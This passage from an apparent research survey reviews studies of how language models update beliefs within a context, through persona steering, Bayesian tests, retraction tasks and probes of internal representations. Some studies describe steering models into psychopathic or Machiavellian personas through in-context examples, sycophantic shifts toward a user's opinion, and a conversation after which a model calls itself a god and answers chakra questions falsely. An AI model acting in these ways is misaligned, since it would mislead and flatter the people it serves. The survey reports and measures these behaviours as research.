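Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and each set defined a persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions with in-character answers. The researchers also steered the model at one layer, using the difference between the average hidden states for in-character and out-of-character answers.

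Belief in the persona rose along a sigmoid when plotted against N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, and steering moved the curve left or right. For each persona, the researchers fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out about three neighbouring steering strengths and used the rest to predict the missing results. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and 0.97 for switch points.

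| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already tends to endorse, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment with permuted labels | 0.96 |

In the sentiment task, the model had to label sentences from financial news as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but the examples swapped the meanings of these labels. The model needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona. The 70-billion-parameter model took on a persona after only a few examples.

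These are strong results for an equation with four constants, but the held-out test was easier than it sounds. The equation predicted belief at steering strengths left out of the fit, but only for personas it had already been fitted to. Each data point was an average over 100 random sequences of examples, so the fit does not show that belief follows the curve in any single conversation. Because the examples soon push belief close to 1, where it stays, any smooth curve with the right switch point would correlate well with the data.

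The additivity is more informative than the S shape because it suggests that steering didn't change how much each example counted. If it had, its effect on the log odds would have grown with the length of the context. The data fitted a constant shift, at least for moderate steering. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. One further model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

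### Stories

Ordinary text rarely supplies a series of examples that all support the same conclusion. *Stories in Space*, described in the last section, studied Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of stories sentence by sentence. In one of the children's stories it used, a boy falls down a hole, finds a group of frightened, trapped creatures and frees them. The model's happiness rating drops when he falls, its sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse when he frees them. A formula based only on the number of sentences could not predict these changes, because the sentences differ so much in what they reveal.

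Bigelow and colleagues describe a belief as moving through a conceptual space, an idea they borrowed from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. The dimensions of this space are attributes, such as how pleasant or how intense an emotion is, and the distance between two points measures how different they are. A concept such as sadness is a region of the space. A belief state is a probability distribution over the space, and it follows a trajectory as the model reads a story. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the study, presents this as a combination of two theories. Each sentence changes how much weight each concept gets, as in Bayesian inference, and similar concepts lie close together, as in Gärdenfors's theory, instead of forming an unordered list.

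If the model uses such a space, its ratings and its hidden states should have the same layout. The researchers reduced each to a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and measured the distances between concepts on both. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92 for six emotions and 0.89 for six genres. The layout of the emotions also resembled one based on human ratings of emotion words (0.93). But the correlation was still 0.71 for a control set of six loosely related concepts, including animals and magic. Six concepts have only 15 distinct pairs, too few to establish that 0.92 is really higher than 0.71. The hidden states also encoded how far the story had progressed, so part of the movement reflects the model's position in the text.

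Steering gave better evidence that the layout matters. Steering towards happiness moved the whole trajectory towards the happy end of the surface. Steering also affected related concepts, so steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between emotions partly predicted the size of these side effects (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation was weaker for genres (0.42), and the distances did not predict the side effects for the control set.

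The spillover conflicts with the persona equation's simplifying assumption that the directions of different concepts barely interfere with one another. The results also depended on how the steering vector was made. When the researchers added a probe's direction at a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, and the ratings changed only when they steered seven layers together. Vectors made from differences between averages worked even when added at only one layer.

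Steering in a straight line also distorts beliefs that lie along a curve, as with the normal distributions in the last section. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same problem with simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for the seven days form a loop, and so do the output probabilities, because the model gives most of the probability left after its top answer to neighbouring days. Distances along such curves in the hidden states closely matched those in the outputs, with correlations from 0.89 to above 0.99 across the four tasks. Straight-line distances matched less well, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages. When the researchers steered from one day to another in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are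 not neighbours. When they steered along the curve, the prediction moved through the days in order. A constant push in one direction therefore describes a choice between two alternatives well, but describes it poorly when the alternatives have an order or a shape of their own.

### What a good fit does not prove

Different formulas can fit a curve that rises with the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve with two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which assume anything about inference. On seven language models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the simple power law, with the Bayesian curve at 0.163. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. In small models trained on synthetic data, however, the Bayesian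 curve made the best predictions from the first 5% of the points. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

In Arora and colleagues' model, every example adds the same amount to the log odds, while in the belief dynamics model the evidence grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. Both count as Bayesian, so calling an account of belief updating Bayesian does not specify how quickly evidence should accumulate. Stricter tests check whether successive beliefs are consistent with one another, as probability theory requires.

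Copying could instead explain why accuracy rises as the context grows, without any inference about a concept. Many transformers contain induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. A longer context gives these heads more to copy. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from inference. They arranged 16 unrelated words in either a ring or a four-by-four grid and had Llama-3.1-8B read long random walks from word to neighbouring word. The model then had to name a neighbour of the last word.

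A curve of the same form as the persona equation fitted the results, with a lower prior for the grid, which takes more information to describe. Kowalyshyn and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model infers the layout, since copying should not depend on how complex the whole layout is. But the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, so a walk of the same length shows each link of the grid less often, which might also slow copying.

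The hidden states are harder to explain by copying alone. When the context mixed walks on the two layouts in equal parts, using the same 16 words, both layouts were visible in separate, perpendicular subspaces. Copying local transitions should have produced a single blend. Adding the average difference between grid and ring contexts to the hidden states also shifted predictions by 45% of the gap between the two, while random directions had almost no effect. The shift was much smaller for links the context had not shown, which suggests that local copying still matters. Transplanting the last token's hidden state from one context to the other in a late layer carried over almost the whole preference, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because that state feeds the output directly. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate side by side.

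Models that behave close to the correct Bayesian answer can reach it in different ways. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the correct belief is known. Over five rounds, a user chooses among three flights, and the model must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers compared two copies of Gemma-2-9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong about the user, and the other on the user's actual choices. They tested whether each model acts like the assistant, represents its beliefs, uses those beliefs, and turns them into a choice as Bayesian theory prescribes.

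| Test | Tuned on the Bayesian assistant | Tuned on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant's recommendations (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy after researchers insert a different belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a formula makes the choice from the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Probes could read beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both models. Inserting a different belief into the hidden states changed the first model's recommendations largely as the theory requires, but the second model's accuracy stayed close to chance. The best flight calculated from the second model's decoded beliefs was also better than the one it recommended (last row of the table), so the model held useful information that it did not fully use. The same calculation made almost no difference for the first model.

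Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the first model updates its belief round by round, as the equations suggest. When they blocked some of its attention links so that information could flow only from each round to the next, agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead let the model gather evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell only to 0.68. Neither route accounts for the model's full performance, but the model relies more on gathering evidence from the whole context than on updating a belief each round. Before fine-tuning, the same Gemma model had agreed with the assistant only slightly more often than chance.

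## Do models revise their beliefs as probability theory requires?

A model's beliefs can follow a smooth curve on average even when individual updates break the rules of probability. Researchers have therefore begun to test individual updates by comparing a model's successive beliefs with one another. Many of these tests don't require a correct answer to compare against, so they also work for questions about the future or about morals.

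### The norms

Under the odds form of Bayes' rule used in the last section, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

One consequence of the rule is easier to test because it doesn't involve the likelihoods. The martingale property requires the expected future belief to equal the present belief. If x stands for whatever an observer might see next, the belief after seeing x is P(H | x), and its expected value is

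Σₓ P(x) P(H | x) = Σₓ P(H and x) = P(H)

An observer of the source from the section on belief states starts undecided between causes A and B, with a belief of 0.50 in A. A 0 arrives with probability 0.55 and raises that belief to 0.73. A 1 arrives with probability 0.45 and lowers it to 0.22. The average new belief, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.50, the same as before. A Bayesian may know that a smaller rise is more likely than a larger fall, but can't expect the belief to rise on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it.

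The property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. An agent that ignores all evidence also satisfies it, since its beliefs never change.

Bayes' rule has no step for removing evidence, so when a source withdraws a statement, the reasoner has to work out the belief again from the remaining evidence. Logicians study this problem in AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) explains that the theory distinguishes revision from contraction, in which a reasoner stops believing a statement without believing its opposite. A reasoner who has two independent reasons for a conclusion should still believe it after losing one of them.

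### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measurement. They collected pairs of earlier and later beliefs from many questions and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + M × earlier belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score indicates entrenchment, where high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. A negative score indicates overreaction, where high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. Suppose beliefs of 0.3 fall to 0.25 on average and beliefs of 0.7 rise to 0.75. The changes are −0.05 and +0.05, so the slope is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

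He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains: forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned in a chain of thought or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read each reasoning step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1.

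With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt gave a positive score. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. A score of 0.103 means that the expected change for a belief of 0.7 is only 0.04 higher than for a belief of 0.3, but this difference is for a single reasoning step and may add up over a long chain. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

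Instructions hardly changed the average score, which was 0.072 when the prompt called for critical thinking, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 when the prompt told the model to hold on to its initial view. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. They could not establish the same link for paper decisions.

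A positive score shows that a model's belief changes are predictable, but overcautious starting beliefs, rather than entrenchment, could account for some of the changes. The proof above averages over what the agent itself expects to see, while the regression averages over what happened on many different questions. These averages agree only if the earlier beliefs are well calibrated. If a model starts at 0.7 for claims that are true 90% of the time, its beliefs will rise on average even if it handles all later evidence correctly. A tentative opening that the judge rates near 0.5, followed by a firm conclusion, would have the same effect.

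### Overreaction and noisy readings

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan laboratory experiments over ten rounds, for example by choosing the ingredients of a chemical reaction. After each round, the researchers gave the models measured results from existing datasets. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated how likely the planner considered each ingredient to be in the best recipe.

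Before interpreting the scores, Akke and colleagues had to deal with a flaw in the method. Suppose the judge reads a belief of 0.5 as 0.6 and then reads the same belief correctly in the next round. The data now show a high belief followed by a fall, although nothing has changed. If σ² is the variance of the reading errors and V the variance of the true beliefs, a perfect Bayesian gets a score of

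M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.1, the score is −0.20, which is further from zero than any average He and colleagues reported. Noise alone can therefore make a rational agent appear to overreact.

The correction replaces the current reading b(t) with the one before it as the predictor:

M = Cov[b(t+1) − b(t), b(t−1)] / Cov[b(t), b(t−1)]

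An error in the earlier reading affects neither of the later two, so it no longer creates a false link. Akke and colleagues checked this on a simulated Bayesian agent with added noise. The original formula gave −0.035, and the corrected one gave 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction fails if the judge misreads the same belief in the same way each time.

After the correction, the models still overreacted at every step and every level of background information. The first update moved beliefs about three times as much as later updates did. Results were similar when beliefs were inferred from the experiments the models chose instead of from their reasoning text, so dramatic wording in the reasoning does not explain the pattern. Overconfident initial beliefs might explain part of it, for the same reason that overcautious ones can make models appear entrenched.

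Independent noise lowers the score, so it cannot have produced the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment. Akke and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the setting. He and colleagues' models mostly elaborated their own reasoning, while the laboratory planners received new data every round and concentrated on it. No experiment has yet varied only the setting while keeping the same models and the same corrected score.

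### When a model's own output becomes evidence

An earlier test used no judge at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, considered data whose order carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeable. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The generated patients contain no new information about the drug. Averaged over many runs, the model's prediction for patient 100 should therefore equal its prediction for patient 51:

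P(Z₅₁ = z | Z₁, …, Z₅₀) = P(Z₁₀₀ = z | Z₁, …, Z₅₀)

If the average shifts, the model has changed its prediction based on its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". They ran three experiments with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average held steady over short generated sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data at the rate Bayesian learning predicts. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

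Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answered the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the output. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, the reverse of the earlier finding. The tasks differ too much to say why the results were opposite. A fixed question has only a few possible answers, and a list of earlier answers may provide information about how the model's probability is split among them.

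A model's sequence of beliefs can be coherent and still settle on wrong answers. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its long sequence of repeated answers. Placing five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

### Checking the size of each update

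Testing whether a model follows Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, which researchers can get by asking the model. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for four probabilities, namely the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens, the probability of that evidence if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the first three determine the fourth. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

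The typical gap between the stated and the calculated belief ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. But the gap depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked how many times out of ten the model would call a statement true, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose to 0.42. Some apparent violations of Bayes' rule are therefore failures to report a probability consistently.

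This kind of test can also be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude and found that their final beliefs were close to those implied by their earlier answers. But in one part of the study, more than 95% of the likelihood ratios were infinite, because the models judged the evidence impossible under the alternative hypothesis. In those cases Bayes' rule gives a final belief of 100% whatever the starting belief, so a model that always answers "100%" would pass.

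Atwell and colleagues used their method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user's opinion may be evidence, so shifting towards it isn't necessarily irrational. They therefore compared prompts in which the user held an opinion with prompts in which a named third person held it. The extra shift in log odds when the opinion was the user's was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B. These shifts would raise a probability of 50% to about 52%, 52% and 65%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 in response to the third person, so most of its conformity had little to do with whose opinion it was.

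Pressure from a user increased the error when the model had already revised its belief too much, and reduced it when the model had revised its belief too little. An agreeable model can therefore come closer to Bayes' rule by accident, so a single average error is a poor way to judge its reasoning.

In a game with known rules, the experimenter can calculate the correct update without asking the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play against opponents of an unknown type. Suppose one type plays action A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. Each time the opponent plays A, the log odds that it is the first type should rise by log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98, whether it is the first round or the fiftieth.

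They compared these correct changes with the changes in the model's stated belief and in a belief that a probe read from the hidden states. In early rounds, the probed beliefs followed the correct changes much more closely than the stated ones did. Both followed them less closely as the games went on. For the probed beliefs, the correlation with the correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple games, and by the third turn of a poker game and a game about hidden identities.

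In the simple games, Llama's probed belief at first changed by about the right amount but later by too little, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Random errors in the probe could explain a falling correlation, but not why the updates became too small. The last section's equation for personas also gives each further example less weight, but in these games every action is equally informative in principle, so giving later actions less weight is an error.

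### When a source takes back the evidence

Park and colleagues tested the withdrawal of information with a simple selection task. Three candidates have scores, and one, B, also has priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. After the model chooses B, the user withdraws B's priority. The answer should then change unless B also has the highest score.

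Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. They often dropped a conclusion when it lost one of its two supports, even though the other was still in the context.

The researchers also adapted three existing tests: bAbI, which requires tracking changes in short stories, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which require logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with results for a short chain of thought after the slash.

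| Task | Before withdrawal | After, answer should stay | After, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 / 74.5 | 93.1 / 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 / 79.8 | 56.4 / 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 / 53.5 | 81.3 / 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 / 41.2 | 42.3 / 58.4 |

Unnecessary changes were the bigger problem in three of the four tasks. In bAbI, the models more often failed when a change was due, and on ProofWriter they got fewer than half of the required changes right. So the models don't have a general bias towards changing or keeping their answers. Models also differed widely. In a follow-up with five of them, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1% of the justified answers in the selection task, while Qwen3-14B kept 17.1%.

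A short chain of thought helped most in cases where the answer should stay the same, presumably because it let the model review the remaining evidence. Telling the models to review that evidence, without a chain of thought, raised accuracy in these cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Bounded Bayesians or not Bayesian at all?

Some of this evidence fits the view that models approximate Bayesian inference with limited resources. Early updates in the simple games were about the right size, and the errors grew as the model had to combine more history. Giving models room to reason corrected some of the errors after a withdrawal. On this view, the errors come from limited computation, and Bayesian inference remains the ideal that models approximate.

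Researchers can attribute almost any error to limited resources. Models became entrenched in one study, overreacted in another and underreacted late in a third. A bounded-resources theory explains these results only if it specifies the limit and predicts the direction of the error in advance. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs in a simulated trial correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, and the deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. The same models could imitate specified non-Bayesian rules in the right direction and by the right amount.

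Language models are not strictly Bayesian, because their violations of probability theory are too systematic to be noise. They are approximately Bayesian over short interactions in which the evidence is clear and is never withdrawn. The approximation is poor for long interactions, withdrawn evidence and open-ended reasoning. Even in those cases, as the games showed, a model's stated beliefs may violate probability theory when the beliefs encoded in its hidden states do not.

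### What training improves

Training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant increased the number of correct answers in the flight task from the last section. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty also rose and fell with the assistant's (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the model trained on users' actual choices). When it made a mistake, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over the third. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either model's accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires.

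Kim and colleagues trained models to make their first answer probabilities match the ones they would settle on later. This sharply reduced the drift. With five sample answers in the prompt, the training also lowered Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.107 to 0.067, with almost no change in accuracy. With only one sample answer, calibration on a set of science questions was worse than when the researchers simply asked the question.

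Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to be more consistent with its own stated probabilities. They trained it either on 600 of its most consistent answers or on pairs of answers in which the more consistent one was marked as better. Both methods reduced violations of Bayes' rule. The first also cut the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds, but largely by raising the effect of the third person's opinion from about zero to 0.66.

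Fine-tuning also taught models to handle withdrawn evidence, at least on the task they were trained on. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of four tasks separately, and the share of justified answers the models kept rose by 32 to 53 percentage points on average. Models trained only on the selection task gained just 2 to 6 points on the other three. They may have learned patterns in that task's answers instead of a general habit of checking what evidence is left.

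## How do representations of words and facts reorganise within one context?

A context can rearrange the hidden states that represent the words in it, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. Their task, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues later reused, places 16 familiar words such as "apple", "sand" and "opera" at random on a four-by-four grid. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads only a list of the words that a random walk on the grid visits.

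The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 positions and plotted the 16 averages on their first two principal components, the two directions along which they varied most. As the list grew from 200 to 1,400 words, the points came to form the grid, with neighbouring words side by side. The change was strongest in the later layers. When Park and colleagues arranged ten fruits and vegetables on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as on the ring.

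A new layout can form without erasing the old one. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the days' usual loop still appeared in the first two principal components, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the shuffled order.

### Measuring the layout

A plot of two directions can mislead, so researchers also use a number, the normalised Dirichlet energy. If h(i) is the average hidden state of word i, and A(i, j) is 1 for linked words and 0 for all others, then

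E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² / Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where both sums run over all pairs of words. The energy is the share of the total squared distance that lies between linked words, so a low value means that neighbours are close together. Suppose three words form a line A-B-C, with links between A and B and between B and C, and each hidden state is a single number.

| Hidden states of A, B, C | Squared distances AB, BC, AC | Energy |
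|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The first arrangement matches the line, and the second puts C between A and B. If all three words were equally far apart, which takes at least two dimensions, the energy would be 0.67. Dividing by the total prevents the energy from falling just because all the hidden states move closer together.

In Llama, the energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues measured those predictions by the total probability the model assigned to valid next words. They conclude that beyond a critical amount of context the model reorganises its hidden states to fit the grid, which allows it to predict well. They call the change sudden, but, as with the persona curves, the logarithmic scale for context length may make it look more abrupt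 than it is. The order of events is also only weak evidence that the reorganisation causes the better predictions, since a single process could produce the layout first and the good predictions a little later.

### Could the grid be a by-product of copying?

Arditi (2026) proposes such a process in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. The induction heads described earlier rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each word into the position after it. The two kinds of head together form an induction circuit. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so whatever the circuit copies is a valid next word. Arditi switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability the model gave to valid next words.

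| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid next word |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 chosen at random from the other heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The grid itself survived the loss of 32 induction heads but not the loss of 32 previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with that of a neighbour. Over many visits, the average for a word then contains a share of all its neighbours. The line A-B-C shows why this is enough. Give the three words unrelated vectors a, b and c, equally long and at right angles, so that the energy starts at 0.67. Then add to each word the average of its neighbours:

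A′ = a + b,  B′ = b + (a + c)/2,  C′ = c + b

B′ now lies exactly halfway between A′ and C′, and the energy is 0.33, the same as for the perfect line. Arditi applied the same mixing to the 16 words of the grid, starting from random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round produced a clear grid.

As Arditi acknowledges, this account doesn't explain why the grid appears late even though previous-token heads work from the start of the list. Better averaging can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always used the same window of 50 positions. The experiment with mixed ring and grid walks, described in the section on growing evidence, is also hard to explain by copying alone, because the two layouts appeared in separate subspaces.

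The plots also call for some caution. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues had the same model read walks on a ring, the ring was clearly visible by 1,400 words. But a version of the energy that adjusts for each word's number of links rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, whereas the theory predicts a fall. A layout can evidently dominate two directions while most of the variation in the hidden states does not follow it.

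### Present but unused

If the layout is a by-product, a model may be unable to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the response, and inert if it is present but does not. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words.

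Their first experiment changed only where the list appeared. In the prefilled condition, the list was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction condition, the list was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply. The models did much worse in the instruction condition, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer, and longer lists did not help. The layout in their hidden states was just as good as in the prefilled condition, if anything slightly better. This result fits the copying account well. A model that continues the list is still at a word from the walk and can look up what followed it before, whereas in the instruction condition the last token is not a word from the walk.

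The second experiment, adaptive world modelling, required the model to use the layout more directly. The model saw the walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairs of words two steps apart in a fixed direction, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%, for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is only slightly better than choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk, which would be right 33% of the time.

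The models could often learn the rule itself. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the small grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that the same words' hidden states matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The model had formed the layout while reading the walk, but its hidden states for later mentions of the words did not fully reflect it.

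Written reasoning helped in part. Lepori and colleagues gave lists of 1,500 words or pairs to four leading reasoning models of 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given coordinates. They also usually identified the grid behind a walk as four-by-four or five-by-five, although the grader accepted any mention of the right grid, even if the words were in the wrong places. Their errors therefore came mainly from working out the layout and using it. Suppressing the written reasoning made Pro worse but sometimes made Flash better.

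A model can fail to use a layout in one prompt but use it in another. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 solved versions of the two-step task before the question. Each had its own walk and its own placement of words, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose for three Qwen3 models on all five layouts tested, and models from other families improved too. Lepori and colleagues had tried solved examples without success, but they used at most three and kept every word in the same place.

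The demonstrations moved the layout but did not improve it. Its energy in the final walk stayed the same, and a probe could identify which words were neighbours equally well with or without the demonstrations. However, probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the final walk was identical. The average hidden state also moved in a direction nearly perpendicular to the subspace that held the layout.

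Matsutani and colleagues then erased the layout from the hidden states and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the layout was greater with demonstrations than without, so the model relied on the layout more when it had demonstrations. The words in the rule's examples also aligned better with the layout, a step that had failed in the earlier study. But the researchers warn that the model still used the layout only partially, and that shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words account for some of the gain in accuracy.

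### Facts that change sign

The experiment determined where words belonged on the grid, but facts are true or false independently of any experiment. Lampinen and colleagues, whose factuality probe appeared in the first section, tracked how models represent facts over whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions about general science and the model's identity, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. They trained the probe on 90% of the questions and used the other 10% to choose which layer to probe.

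The probe's logistic regression finds a direction in the hidden states, and the position of an answer along it is the score φ. The margin adds up how far the correct answers score above the incorrect ones:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe places false answers on the true side.

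The opposite-day prompt, which had reversed the first version of this probe, served as a control. It contains an instruction to give the opposite of every real answer and two questions with reversed answers. The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data but labelled them according to the facts, so the new probe had to find a direction that stayed the same when the prompt reversed the model's behaviour.

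They used this probe on two conversations that other models had written. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the power of chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

| Questions about | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
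|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe's margin followed the same pattern. It stayed positive for general questions and became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The researchers scored a claim to subjective experience as false, which some philosophers would dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

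Who had written the conversation made little difference. When Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings flipped in much the same way. The format mattered more. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had explicitly asked for, readings on the story's claims hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations did.

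The readings could also change back. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings alternated with the speaker. In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions also shrank.

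Readings changed less in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion one. The cause may be size itself or the small model's poorer handling of long contexts. The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no earlier text, so a later flip on those questions would have been uninformative.

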